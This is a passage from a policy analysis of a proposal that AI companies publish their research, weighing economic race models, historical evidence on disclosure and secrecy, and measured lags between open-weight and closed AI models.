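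Nevin Freeman, who hosts Buying Into the Singularity, told two members of the Plan A team that compulsory publication might encourage researchers more than the loss of profit discouraged them. Researchers enjoy discovering things and getting credit for it. Freeman thinks DeepMind and the early OpenAI published so many papers because they could not have attracted good people otherwise. Under compulsory publication, every AI company would offer the recognition of an academic career along with an enormous budget. Freeman would expect faster progress worldwide unless regulators banned particular lines of research.

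Romeo Dean conceded in reply to this argument that regulation has to do most of the slowing. He estimates, with uncertainty, that algorithms become about ten times more efficient each year if nothing slows progress. After five years at that rate, one chip could do what 100,000 chips did before. A project with 0.1% of the world's compute would then have the equivalent of 100 times all the compute in the world at the start. At that point, Dean said, even large numbers of linked consumer machines might become a worry. Someone with an open-weight model would also benefit, but only from the improvements that work on that model.

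Some supporters of openness are counting on it to speed up research. *Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a LessWrong post from the 2023 debate over a proposed six-month pause, argued for making all code and training data public, on the grounds that anyone who developed AI in secret would fall behind the open community and make more lasting mistakes. A commenter replied that a secret project could combine its own discoveries with everything others published. This seems right, and it limits the disadvantage of working in secret. The argument also fits badly with Plan A, because secret projects fall behind an open community only if that community moves quickly, and Plan A is meant to slow it down through publication.

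### Krier's objection

Séb Krier, the critic who works at an AI company, thinks the loss of incentive is real and harmful, writing that "compulsory disclosure will damage incentives to come up with the remaining algorithmic innovation" (quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*). Krier also rejects the claim that holding back the leading companies would help spread AI more widely, comparing it to calling rent control a policy for housing supply. Krier thinks anyone who wants AI to spread should encourage companies to build and sell products.

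The economic reasoning behind this objection goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow noted that an invention is mostly information, which costs a lot to produce and very little to pass on. Once it exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free, but then the inventor earns nothing. Selling it is also difficult, because a buyer can't judge what the information is worth without seeing it, and one who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Arrow concluded that private firms would spend too little on research, particularly basic research, and that governments or other bodies that don't depend on profit would need to pay for some of it.

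Arrow assumed that society wants more invention. Plan A aims for fewer new algorithms, at least for some years, so it treats the weaker incentive to invent, which Arrow saw as a problem, as a benefit. The Plan A reply to Krier calls the weaker commercial incentive "a feature, not a bug", because nobody can erase an algorithm from people's memories once someone has discovered it. The reply also rejects Krier's suggestion that Plan A expects little effect on profits, saying that in the short run the plan would cut AI companies' profits dramatically compared with an unrestricted race. The METR researcher who supports the rule in Planned Obsolescence describes it as essentially wiping out the companies' "ludicrously valuable IP".

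The two sides therefore agree about the direction of the effect but disagree about whether it is good. Krier is right that some of the lost algorithms would have made useful services cheaper or helped with alignment. Plan A answers that larger training runs would still produce better models. But both sides assume that the weaker incentive to do research would slow progress more than sharing results would speed it up. If Freeman is right that it wouldn't, Krier has less reason to fear for innovation, and Plan A loses its second layer of defence against rapid algorithmic progress.

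Krier also cites a finding by Epoch AI that algorithmic improvements have become less important relative to compute since about 2018. If so, disclosure would do less damage than Krier fears, but also less to slow the race, because most progress would continue without new algorithms.

### Prizes for coming first

Arrow looked mainly at whether research pays. Later economists asked how fast firms work when several of them want the same discovery. In the models of Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980), each firm chooses how much to spend, and spending more raises its chance of succeeding in any given month. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm ignores the damage its success would do to the others' chances, so together they can spend more than would be best for society. The effect of extra rivals depends on when firms pay for their research. Extra rivals make each firm spend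 less in Loury's model, where firms pay in advance, but more in Lee and Wilde's, where they pay as they go.

In these models, the more a firm gains by winning rather than losing, the more it hurries. In the worked example, the winner under secrecy earns $120 million and the loser earns nothing. Disclosure shrinks that difference to $30 million, so each firm has less reason to hurry toward any one discovery. But disclosure also lets the loser catch up with the winner before the race for the next discovery. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that later models of research races let firms watch each other's progress, and that a firm that falls behind in such a race can become discouraged. If that firm could read the leader's work, it would have more reason to stay in. Disclosure could therefore make the contest for each discovery less intense while keeping more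 companies in the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds an accident that harms everybody, which none of these older models includes. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds if another team wins, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

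When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more care than that, the second team would do better to take less care and overtake it. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.2. Total research transparency would shrink the lead by making algorithms public, which is a problem for safety. Publication might also reduce enmity, since losing matters less when the loser can copy the winner. If enmity fell to 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for full safety. The effect of publication therefore depends on whether the lead or the enmity falls by a larger proportion. A single final prize that the winner doesn't have to share would keep enmity high.

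Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that more information about capabilities made a disaster more likely. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found a more mixed result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A team that learns it is far ahead or far behind has less reason to take risks, but teams that learn they are close may take more. Total research transparency would bring companies closer together and let them see how close they were. In these models, that combination is dangerous unless the prize for winning also shrinks.

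Bostrom (2017) raised a similar worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals, but was more doubtful about sharing code and science, because this could make competition so tight that no developer could adopt a safety measure that caused delay without falling behind. The concern applies most directly when nothing limits the pace of research. Plan A would limit it, so the danger would return mainly if the limit failed.

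People in experiments don't always behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. If companies behave the same way, disclosure could lead laggards to choose unsafe development less often by helping them catch up. Participants also chose the unsafe option often in every version of the game, including the one where the private risk could reach 90%. A two-player game is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

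### Two recent models of AI companies

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and any firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. The firms race if this risk is low and hold back if it is high, and in between either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its internal progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from breaking a tacit agreement to hold back.

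This supports transparency about how capable a company's models are, but it doesn't show that companies need to publish how they built them. The economic model also suggests that sharing advances would weaken the incentive to make them but not remove it. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so if every advance reached both firms at once, each would still gain from it at the rate α − β.

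*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for Plan A's argument. Gan models three companies that decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. In the model, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

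Gan measures each company's haste by the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) for which it would accept a month's delay. For a racing company, this is 8.3% a month. The company's impatience and its disregard for two-thirds of the danger it creates explain only 0.75% a month, so the contest for the prize must account for the rest.

Now suppose every company publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead. Each company's research also moves the other two forward, so each company bears all the danger that its research adds. The only remaining reason to hurry is impatience, which by Gan's discount rate comes to about 0.25% a month, and the companies slow down to the pace of the common rule. This mechanism differs a little from the one in Plan A, where companies stop looking for algorithms because a discovery would no longer be profitable.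 In Gan's model AI is still very profitable, but each company would rather wait until it is safer because it can't get ahead by hurrying.

The result depends on instant and complete publication. Gan lists three ways in which real conditions differ: releases come with a lag, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish. The fitted numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a lag matters. A company that arrives 12 months before two equal rivals raises its chance of the prize from 33% to about 55%, while one that arrives 3 months early raises it to about 39%. A three-month lead is therefore still worth competing for, but it is worth only roughly a quarter as much as a twelve-month one, which matches the fall from 120 to 30 million dollars in the worked example.

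Several of the model's numbers, including the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies, come from the AI Futures Project itself, so the model isn't independent evidence that publication would add four years. It assumes that companies fear a catastrophe and know roughly how likely it is, but executives who thought the risk was small would have much less reason to slow down. It also leaves out income from customers, which in practice would reward a company for moving early.

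In Gan's model, all the danger comes from the three companies. The most important omission for open-weight AI is outsiders who could misuse a published method by applying it to a downloaded AI model. Publication looks safe in Gan's model partly because of this omission.

### Sharing the model and keeping the method

Internal model transparency, another proposal from 2026, is meant to weaken the race without requiring companies to publish any research. Once a company started using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at rival companies use that model too. The proposal is aimed at models that speed up AI research, since a company with the best one can use it to overtake its rivals in every other field.

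Suppose one company has the best coding model and a rival has the best scientific data. At present, the first company can use its coding model to build a better science model than the rival's. Under the proposal, the rival could use the same coding model with its superior data and build the better science model itself. The first company would have paid for an advantage that helped its competitor more. Each company would therefore prefer to let another build the expensive coding model and to spend its own money on things it doesn't have to share. If they all reasoned this way, they would invest less in automating AI research, and progress would slow without any regulator setting a limit.

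The proposal's author admits that it would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, because lagging companies would get better tools and rejoin the race. With more companies competing seriously, a slowdown would also be harder to agree on later. Total research transparency faces the same conflict between sharing and incentives, but here the two effects would come at different times. Lagging companies would benefit as soon as the rule took effect, whereas the leaders would cut their spending only as they planned new models.

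They might not cut it by much. As the author also acknowledges, coding models earn a great deal from ordinary customers, and the rule would not affect that income. Suppose that, of the 10 million dollars a month in the earlier example, 6 million came from sales and 4 million from faster internal research. If the rule removed the whole benefit to research, twelve months of secrecy would still bring in 72 million, and the 50-million project would go ahead. Total research transparency with a three-month lag would have stopped it.

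Internal model transparency is much safer when it comes to open-weight models, because the public would learn no new methods. Rival companies could use the model's outputs for distillation, but someone at home with a downloaded model would gain nothing directly. The drawback is that the public would learn no more than it does now about how companies train their models.

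## Measured effects of disclosure and secrecy in other fields

Theory alone can't show whether publication slows research or speeds it up. In a few cases outside AI, a law or contract changed who could see or use some research but left similar research unaffected, so economists can compare the two. The best-documented cases involve American patents, wartime secrecy orders, human genes and laboratory mice.

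### Follow-on work

Before the American Inventor's Protection Act, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The act made the office publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) matched 316,563 US patents to European applications for the same inventions. The European Patent Office already published applications after 18 months, so anything else that made these inventions more influential should have helped both the US patent and its European counterpart.

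Relative to their European twins, US patents filed after the change received 14.7% more citations from other inventors' patents over ten years. The difference was negative at three years and 5.7% at five. The first few citations also arrived 25 to 29% sooner, though part of that is automatic, because nobody can cite an application before seeing it.

The main weakness is that the European twin was already public, so the study measures the effect of a second publication. Hegde and colleagues think this makes their estimate too low. When they used Japanese twins, which few Americans can read, the wait for a first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% for European ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of learning, since a patent examiner might add one because the American document is easier to find. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) reports that licensing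 deals in the biomedical industry came about 10 months sooner after the law, which is harder to attribute to examiners.

Patent secrecy during the Second World War provides a test in the other direction. Under a law of July 1940, the patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret. It lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, so applications sealed early in the war usually stayed secret for years, and those sealed near the end for only months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared the two groups, using ordinary patents from the same fields and years as a baseline. Among sealed patents whose owners had no government research contract, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940.

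The missing citations were mostly from inventions filed three or four years later. The gap then faded, so inventors seem to have skipped a generation of follow-on work before they resumed building on the ideas. Gross found no such loss for government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The comparison assumes that officials applied the same standard throughout the war, which the records support fairly well. However, the citation data begin in 1947, so they omit any earlier follow-on work.

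The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. In 2001 Celera held 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Each became free for anyone to use once the public project resequenced it in 2002 or 2003. By 2009, 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted medically promising genes first. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, corrects for this in several ways and estimates that Celera's control reduced follow-on research and product development by 20 to 30%.

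Her cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project made 1,047 of them freely available in 2002 and another 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene does not predict which year it became available. Scientists' knowledge of the later group stayed roughly a year behind their knowledge of the earlier one, so even a short restriction had a lasting effect.

Anyone could view Celera's data for free, though, and academics could publish papers based on them. Celera restricted copying and commercial use, so the study measures the effect of limits on use, not of secrecy. Total research transparency would presumably remove both, since rivals are supposed to copy what they read.

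### Who joined in, and what they worked on

The mouse study gives the most detail about who uses newly opened research. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics needed expensive licences to use them and had to report to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. Access to mice made by other methods, such as the common "knock-out" technique, did not change.

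*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) tracked citations to the papers that first described each mouse. The sample had 2,171 mice, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). About a tenth of them fell under the agreements, according to the study's 2009 version. Williams reports that an early version found a 20 to 40% rise in citations for the affected mice. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited that mouse, and the citing papers used more keywords that nobody had previously linked to it.

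The agreements lowered the price of the mice, removed DuPont's claims on later discoveries and put the mice in a large public repository at the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of legal permission from that of easier delivery. The result may also partly reflect laboratories that had used the mice quietly before 1998 and began to cite them only when it was safe.

The patent law also changed the direction of research. Hegde and colleagues measured how much each patent overlapped with others filed in the same field one and a half to three years later. Overlap rose by about 12% for patents in the middle of the range and fell by about 2% among the closest 5%. Inventors apparently borrowed more from moderately distant work and avoided repeating direct competitors' work. The theory predicts this saving from less duplication, although it was small for the closest patents.

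In both cases outsiders gained the most. The mice attracted newcomers, and the patent law did more for inventions by foreigners, whose work Americans were less likely to hear about in other ways. This is good for scientific progress but less welcome if the outsiders include people who want to modify an open-weight model for harm.

### Original research

In 1999, 26 Nobel laureates wrote to the US Senate that publishing patent applications at 18 months would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions. Hegde and colleagues found instead that earlier disclosure increased research spending. The law affected some companies more than others because the patent office was much slower in some fields. A company whose disclosures moved forward by about 16 months more than another's raised its research spending by about 4% relative to that company. Hegde and colleagues compare this to the effect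 of raising the US research tax credit from 20% to 26%.

This estimate is weaker than the one for citations because it has no European twins for comparison. It compares listed companies in slow fields with those in fast ones between 1998 and 2003. The average wait for digital communications patents was 48 months, so companies in that field count as heavily affected, but they were also going through the dot-com boom and crash. Research spending moved in parallel at the most and least affected companies before the law, which supports the estimate but can't rule out a separate effect of the crash.

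The law was also mild. An inventor still got the patent, could claim royalties for use between publication and grant, and could opt out by giving up foreign protection, as 8.6% of successful applicants did. Hegde and colleagues (2023) estimate in the published version that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. Companies learned more about their rivals while keeping their own exclusive rights, so it isn't surprising that research didn't fall.

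Another study of the same law, by Kim and Valentine (2021), compared how long each company's patents had stayed secret with how long its rivals' had. According to Hegde and colleagues, it found that citations and research spending rose more the more a company stood to learn relative to what it had to reveal. In AI, the leading company would reveal more than it learned, so an average effect across the industry could hide a drop in the leader's incentive to do research.

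After 2000, owners renewed fewer of their patents, and new patents made narrower claims and drew on a smaller range of earlier work. Hegde and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inventors were making smaller advances. The evidence is only a before-and-after comparison, but it fits the prediction that disclosure favours cheap projects over expensive ones.

The wartime secrecy orders also deprived inventors of profit, because a sealed application brought no patent and the owner usually couldn't sell the invention. Gross searched the catalogues of DuPont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did until after 1946. Firms responded by leaving the affected fields. A firm with all its wartime applications in a field sealed was about 27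 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than one with hardly any sealed. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s, long after the orders had ended. Small firms reacted most strongly.

This study of secrecy offers some support for Plan A's claim about disclosure. Secrecy and disclosure both take away an inventor's exclusive use of a discovery, and the wartime firms moved their research elsewhere when that happened. But they often lost the whole market for the invention, whereas an AI company under Plan A could still sell access to its models. Gross also can't tell whether the firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents.

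The other two cases provide less evidence about incentives. Scientists kept creating new Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements, but most of these scientists were academics who had never relied on licence fees for income. Williams doesn't assess whether Celera would have started sequencing without the prospect of exclusive rights. After Celera started, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. Exclusive rights may thus have sped up the sequencing while slowing the research that followed.

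### How long companies keep secrets anyway

The effect of compulsory publication depends on how long the secret would have lasted without it. Edwin Mansfield (1985) found, using data from 100 American firms, that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year. These are the firms' own estimates, made before the internet, and rivals who knew how a product or process worked could not necessarily reproduce it.

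Studies find longer delays when they measure the time until knowledge is visibly used. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure the most common delay, and found 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. The difference from Mansfield's figures is roughly the time people need to turn what they have heard into their own work.

If Mansfield's figures are right, close competitors already knew most of what was published at 18 months. Publication mainly informed people outside the usual channels of gossip, job changes and reverse engineering, which fits the finding that foreign and more distant inventions gained most. This would also explain why the law didn't discourage research, since the competitors a firm feared most already had the information. Immediate publication would also remove secrecy in the first year, when keeping information from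 close competitors is worth the most.

### Secrecy and openness in the face of danger

These studies barely address misuse. A few historical cases address it directly, but they have no comparison group, and interpreting them requires much more judgement.

In early 1939, soon after German chemists reported that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on whether the splitting released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published its results in March and April. By the end of April, German scientists had alerted their government to the military possibilities.

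A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, worked better. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. American journals agreed to hold back sensitive papers, and reports on plutonium submitted in early 1941 appeared only in 1946. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that it wouldn't work, so the German project relied on scarce heavy water. Publishing Fermi's measurement might have exposed the mistake. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because pure graphite was expensive and the German effort was small.

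In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had vanished from Western journals, took this as a clue to secret research, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Withholding papers for about five years probably gained some time against Germany, but less against the Soviet Union, which had agents inside the project. Wartime secrecy orders on patents also kept material from the general public. Gross traced new technical words from the secret patents and found that their use in books and other patents jumped only in 1945. Fewer than 800 orders were still in force at the end of that year, and most of them covered nuclear energy.

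Niels Bohr argued for openness instead. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project before using the weapon, hoping to prevent an arms race, but neither agreed. On 9 June 1950 he published an open letter to the United Nations calling for "an open world", in which countries would have free access to information about one another, including their science. He thought mutual openness was the only basis for trust between powers that could destroy each other. Plan A has a similar reason for letting the United States and China see into each other's data centres. The Korean War began 16 days after the letter, and governments did not adopt Bohr's proposal, so it cannot be judged by its results.

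At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, several countries released previously secret reactor research, including the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used fuel. India drew on that chemistry for its own extraction plant and exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The published method was dangerous mainly when someone already had a reactor. Holders of open-weight models are in a similar position, since they already have the part that is hardest to make.

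In the most recent case, from biology, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu in 2011 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. That December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods or the full list of mutations. Flu researchers also paused such experiments, first for 60 days and eventually for about a year.

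The redaction never took place. Officials wanted to send the missing details to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified, and export laws were an obstacle. Fouchier had also described the main findings at a conference before the board ruled. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June, less than a year after submission.

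Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people had the skill and the laboratory to repeat the work, and a catastrophe with a small yearly probability would probably not have happened yet. The dispute is more useful as evidence about filtered transparency. Redacting a report is easy, but getting the redacted part to the right people requires rules and a trusted channel, which must be set up before anyone produces a dangerous result.

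### How far the evidence applies to AI

The largest difference is timing. Inventors file for a patent when they have something that works, and the public sees it 18 months later. Total research transparency would expose experiments while they are still running. At the tenfold yearly rate that Romeo Dean estimated, algorithms would become about 32 times more efficient during an 18-month delay. Because of this delay, a rule modelled on patent law would do little to reduce the secrecy that matters in AI, and the mild effect of patent disclosure on research spending is a poor guide to the effect of immediate publication.

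The evidence on follow-on work should transfer better. Easier access increased it in all four cases, though the barriers differed: late publication, a ban on disclosure, a restrictive contract and an expensive licence. Most estimates are between about 15% and 40%, and a faster, more complete rule could well have a larger effect. More follow-on work is both a benefit and a drawback for Plan A, and none of the studies counted harmful uses, so they can't show what share of the extra work would be dangerous.

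The nearest precedent for immediate disclosure is the Human Genome Project. From 1996, its laboratories followed the "Bermuda rules", which required them to post new gene sequences online within 24 hours. The laboratories relied on public grants and had no product to protect, and they posted data rather than every failed experiment. Even so, the project shows that a large scientific effort can publish daily and still finish. A covert AI project would have the same advantage as Celera, which was free to download the public sequences every day and combine them with its own, without having to share its own on the same terms.

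## Observed first-mover advantage and imitation among AI developers

Two of AI companies' most important discoveries were the transformer, which Google published in full, and the method behind reasoning models, which OpenAI mostly kept secret. Rivals caught up in both cases, and the advantage each company kept afterwards depended on much more than secrecy.

### The transformer

Eight Google researchers posted "Attention Is All You Need" in June 2017. Earlier language models processed text one word at a time, which left much of a chip idle. The transformer, which the paper introduced, processes a whole passage at once and computes, for each word, how much weight to give every other word. Chips can do these calculations in parallel, so developers could train much larger models in the same time. Google also released working code.

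"Attention Is All You Need", published by Google researchers in June 2017, introduced the transformer. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design within a year, in June 2018. Google followed with BERT in October and was using it in its search engine a year later. In 2020 OpenAI scaled the design up to the 175 billion weights of GPT-3. Google announced a conversational model in 2021 but did not offer it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened its rival, Bard, to users almost four months later. By the end of 2023 all eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper had left Google, most of them for startups.

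OpenAI adopted the transformer a year after Google published it, but took more than five years to turn it into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted. For most of that time Google had the design, the chips, the data and the inventors. It also obtained a patent, which it apparently never enforced. OpenAI got ahead by committing more heavily to scale and by being willing to release a chatbot. Without publication, OpenAI would have had to find the design or a substitute itself, but publication doesn't explain why Google was slower to use its own invention. OpenAI gained the lasting advantage by having the first popular product, although the method behind it was public.

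### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make that reasoning more productive. The announcement showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI reported that the full o1 model scored 74% on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its older GPT-4o. The announcement left out the algorithm, the training problems and the model's size. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

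The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, with the weights and a paper explaining the training. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, but it scored lower on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the WeirdML test of unusual programming tasks, puts the lag at 4.3 months, counting from o1-preview. The lag was less than seven weeks counting from the full o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

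In the core of DeepSeek's method, the model attempts the same problem many times, and a program marks each attempt 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An attempt's score is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the right ones. DeepSeek had published this scoring rule in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI therefore couldn't keep the whole idea secret, and by announcing o1 it showed everyone that the approach was worth pursuing.

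Imitation got cheaper once the full recipe was public. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small arithmetic game for about $30 of computing. But a competitive model still needed a strong base model and far more compute.

DeepSeek gained much more fame than business. Its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart within a week, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, though it fits with OpenAI keeping its customers. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out.

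A more recent secret lasted about as long. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported similarly strong abilities in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

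Rivals took a year to build on the published transformer and around five months to match the two secret advances. Far more people and money were devoted to AI in 2024 than in 2017, and developers by then knew how useful a new method could be, so the shorter time doesn't mean that secrecy speeds up copying.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The WeirdML team used 17 tests and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open model reaching it.

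The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs the models itself and includes tests that developers have not seen. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at skill in cyberattack and defence.

| Source | Open models | Estimated lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 |
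| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best available, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best available, private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 |

Estimates of the lag between closed and open models vary partly because they count from different releases. In April 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). The lag is eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 had matched, and five if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not. Epoch AI counts from the release of the model not yet matched. It also treats a closed model as matched unless that model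 is significantly better, which shortens the average lag from six months to four.

The choice of tests matters even more. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on tests CAISI had fixed in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Likewise, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model level with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, while yaroslavvb's index gives a lag of 3.4 months. Developers can train toward well-known tests, deliberately or by failing to filter the questions out of their data, so scores on private tests are probably the better guide.

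CAISI also estimates the difference in success rates, which a lag in months doesn't measure. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

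A single number can also hide large differences between skills. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a public ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later UK AISI and CAISI tested it in a simulated attack on a company network. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

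All these estimates have errors that are hard to correct. Closed companies sometimes hold back their best models, which makes the true gap larger than the measured one. But testers often run open models through outside hosting services to protect private questions, and a faulty host would make the gap look too large. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for 2023 to 2025, and the WeirdML team thinks the gap has grown since R1, but UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months.

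### When frontier performance reaches consumer hardware

Most people can't run the strongest open models at home. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, and a top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision, so it fits easily.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, an ordinary user can now run a model comparable to the best closed model of late 2025. Test scores may overstate small models' abilities, though. One commenter on the WeirdML team's analysis uses a 27-billion-weight model for programming and likes it partly because it needs close supervision.

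The same commenter notes that some uses depend on a model reaching an absolute level of ability, however far ahead the frontier is. This applies to dangerous uses too. If a given level of ability enables mass harm, a steady one-year lag behind the frontier only delays when anyone with a gaming computer has that ability.

### What companies stopped publishing

Leading laboratories used to publish much more. In its 2020 GPT-3 paper, OpenAI gave the model's size, architecture and mix of training data, and withheld only the weights. In 2022, DeepMind published experiments on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and competitors soon used the results.

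In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI broke with earlier practice by disclosing nothing about the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Google became stricter about publishing around the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, had told staff to share papers only after their work had become products. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind was imposing a six-month delay on papers it considered strategic. Open models now lag closed ones by about that long, so such an embargo may end just as the secret loses its value.

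Companies still publish test scores, prices and long safety reports. They generally withhold model size, data, practice problems, post-training details and the raw reasoning that a rival could use for distillation. Epoch AI's data gives no training compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash or some of the newest Chinese models, although Chinese companies usually disclose more about their designs and training methods than American ones do.

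### How methods leak anyway

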